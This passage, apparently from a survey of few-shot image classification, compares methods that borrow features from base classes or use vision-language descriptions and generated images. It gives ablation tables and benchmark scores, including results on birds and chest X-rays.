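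The benefit also depends on what the base classes include. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 21.30 points for malamutes, whose closest base class had a similarity of 93%, and 9.77 points for ants, whose closest had a similarity of 71%, but they give only three such examples. The support image still matters, since leaving it out of the estimated centre reduced accuracy from 68.57% to 59.38%. *Adaptive Distribution Calibration for Few-Shot Learning with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) criticises the method for giving the two chosen base classes equal weight and ignoring useful information in all the others.

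*BaseTransformers* (Maniparambil, McGuinness and O'Connor, 2022) borrows parts of images instead of statistics for whole classes. The paper gives the example of a centaur, whose prototype one could assemble from a human torso and a horse's body. This inductive method samples images from the five base classes closest in meaning to the new one. An attention layer compares each region of the support image with each region of these base images, then adds the best-matching features to the prototype.

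To find out what the base images contribute, Maniparambil and colleagues compared this with a version whose attention layer could use only the support images. Both had the same settings and were tested on miniImageNet with a ResNet-12.

| Images per class | Support images only | With base images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.34 | 70.80 | 4.46 |
| 2 | 73.12 | 74.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 77.33 | 78.10 | 0.77 |
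| 4 | 79.80 | 80.23 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 82.01 | 82.37 | 0.36 |

The remedy's accuracy gain shrank by two thirds when each class had a second labelled image. This is one of the clearest signs that the remedy was supplying something the second image also provides.

Much of the improvement came from the class name. When the method searched for similar base classes by comparing images, one-shot accuracy was 67.40%, only about a point higher than with support images alone. Searching by name raised it to 70.88%. A single image is unreliable even for identifying which known classes resemble the new one. When the search used a network that was also trained on the novel classes, accuracy reached 72.38% on miniImageNet. On tieredImageNet it rose from 72.46% to 76.55%, so better matching would still help on that dataset.

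### Describing or drawing the missing examples

The strongest recent inductive methods use class names much more directly. VT-FSL, which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2025, gives the support image and the class name to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The model writes a description of the class, and an image generator uses it to create a new example. VT-FSL also uses the description to adjust the support image's embedding, then mixes the result with a prototype that includes the generated image. The large models run only once per class, before classification begins.

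*DVLA-RL* (Li, Meng and colleagues, February 2026) uses text but no generated images. A vision-language model lists visible attributes of the class, such as the corded white coat of a Komondor dog. The method keeps the attributes that best fit the class name, about five of them, and has the model combine them into a description. It then feeds the attributes and the description into the backbone, where a small network trained by reinforcement learning sets how much each layer draws on the image and how much on the text alone.

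The table compares these two with SemFew and ECER, which also use text from language models. All scores are for inductive 5-way tasks.

| Method | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot | tieredImageNet 1-shot | tieredImageNet 5-shot | CIFAR-FS 1-shot | CIFAR-FS 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemFew (2024) | 78.94 | 86.49 | 82.37 | 89.89 | 84.34 | 89.11 |
| ECER (2025) | 81.14 | – | 81.81 | – | 86.01 | – |
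| VT-FSL (2025) | 83.66 | 88.38 | 88.02 | 91.71 | 88.67 | 91.45 |
| DVLA-RL (2026) | 81.69 | 88.25 | 83.02 | 91.71 | 87.18 | 90.59 |

On miniImageNet, one-shot VT-FSL beats the five-shot accuracy of every ResNet-12 method in the earlier table of benchmark scores. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because VT-FSL enlarges its images to 224 × 224 pixels and its backbone is a small transformer. A better test keeps the trained network fixed and changes only what goes into the prototype:

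| Contents of the VT-FSL prototype | 1-shot | 5-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 71.63 | 86.13 | 14.50 |
| With description | 80.05 | 86.92 | 6.87 |
| With generated images | 82.83 | 87.55 | 4.72 |
| With both | 83.66 | 88.38 | 4.72 |

Adding the description and the generated image removed 42% of the mistakes at one shot and 16% at five, which closed most of the gap between the two without changing the backbone. Either addition alone recovers most of the accuracy that they recover together, so their effects overlap considerably. That makes sense if both help the classifier identify which features of the photograph belong to the class.

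Unlike a crop or a flipped copy, a generated image can show the class in a new pose and setting, because it draws on the many pictures the generator was trained on. But extra generated images are less useful than extra photographs. In one-shot tasks, accuracy rose with the first one to three generated images per class, then levelled off or fell slightly.

The large models also bring back the problem of familiar test classes. When Li and colleagues gave the miniImageNet tasks to the vision-language model alone, it scored 82.41% with one example per class and 83.22% with five. It was about as accurate as DVLA-RL at one shot, but four more photographs per class added only 0.81 percentage points. They conclude that such models are better at writing descriptions than at classifying, which the five-shot scores support. The one-shot score also suggests that the model had already learned the classes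 and hardly needed the examples.

DVLA-RL improved accuracy much less on images further from everyday photographs. After training on miniImageNet, it scored 67.46% on one-shot bird tasks, nearly 16 points above the best earlier method in the comparison. On chest X-rays it scored 23.47%, 0.24 points above the best earlier method and not far above chance. With five X-rays per class, it reached 26.94%.
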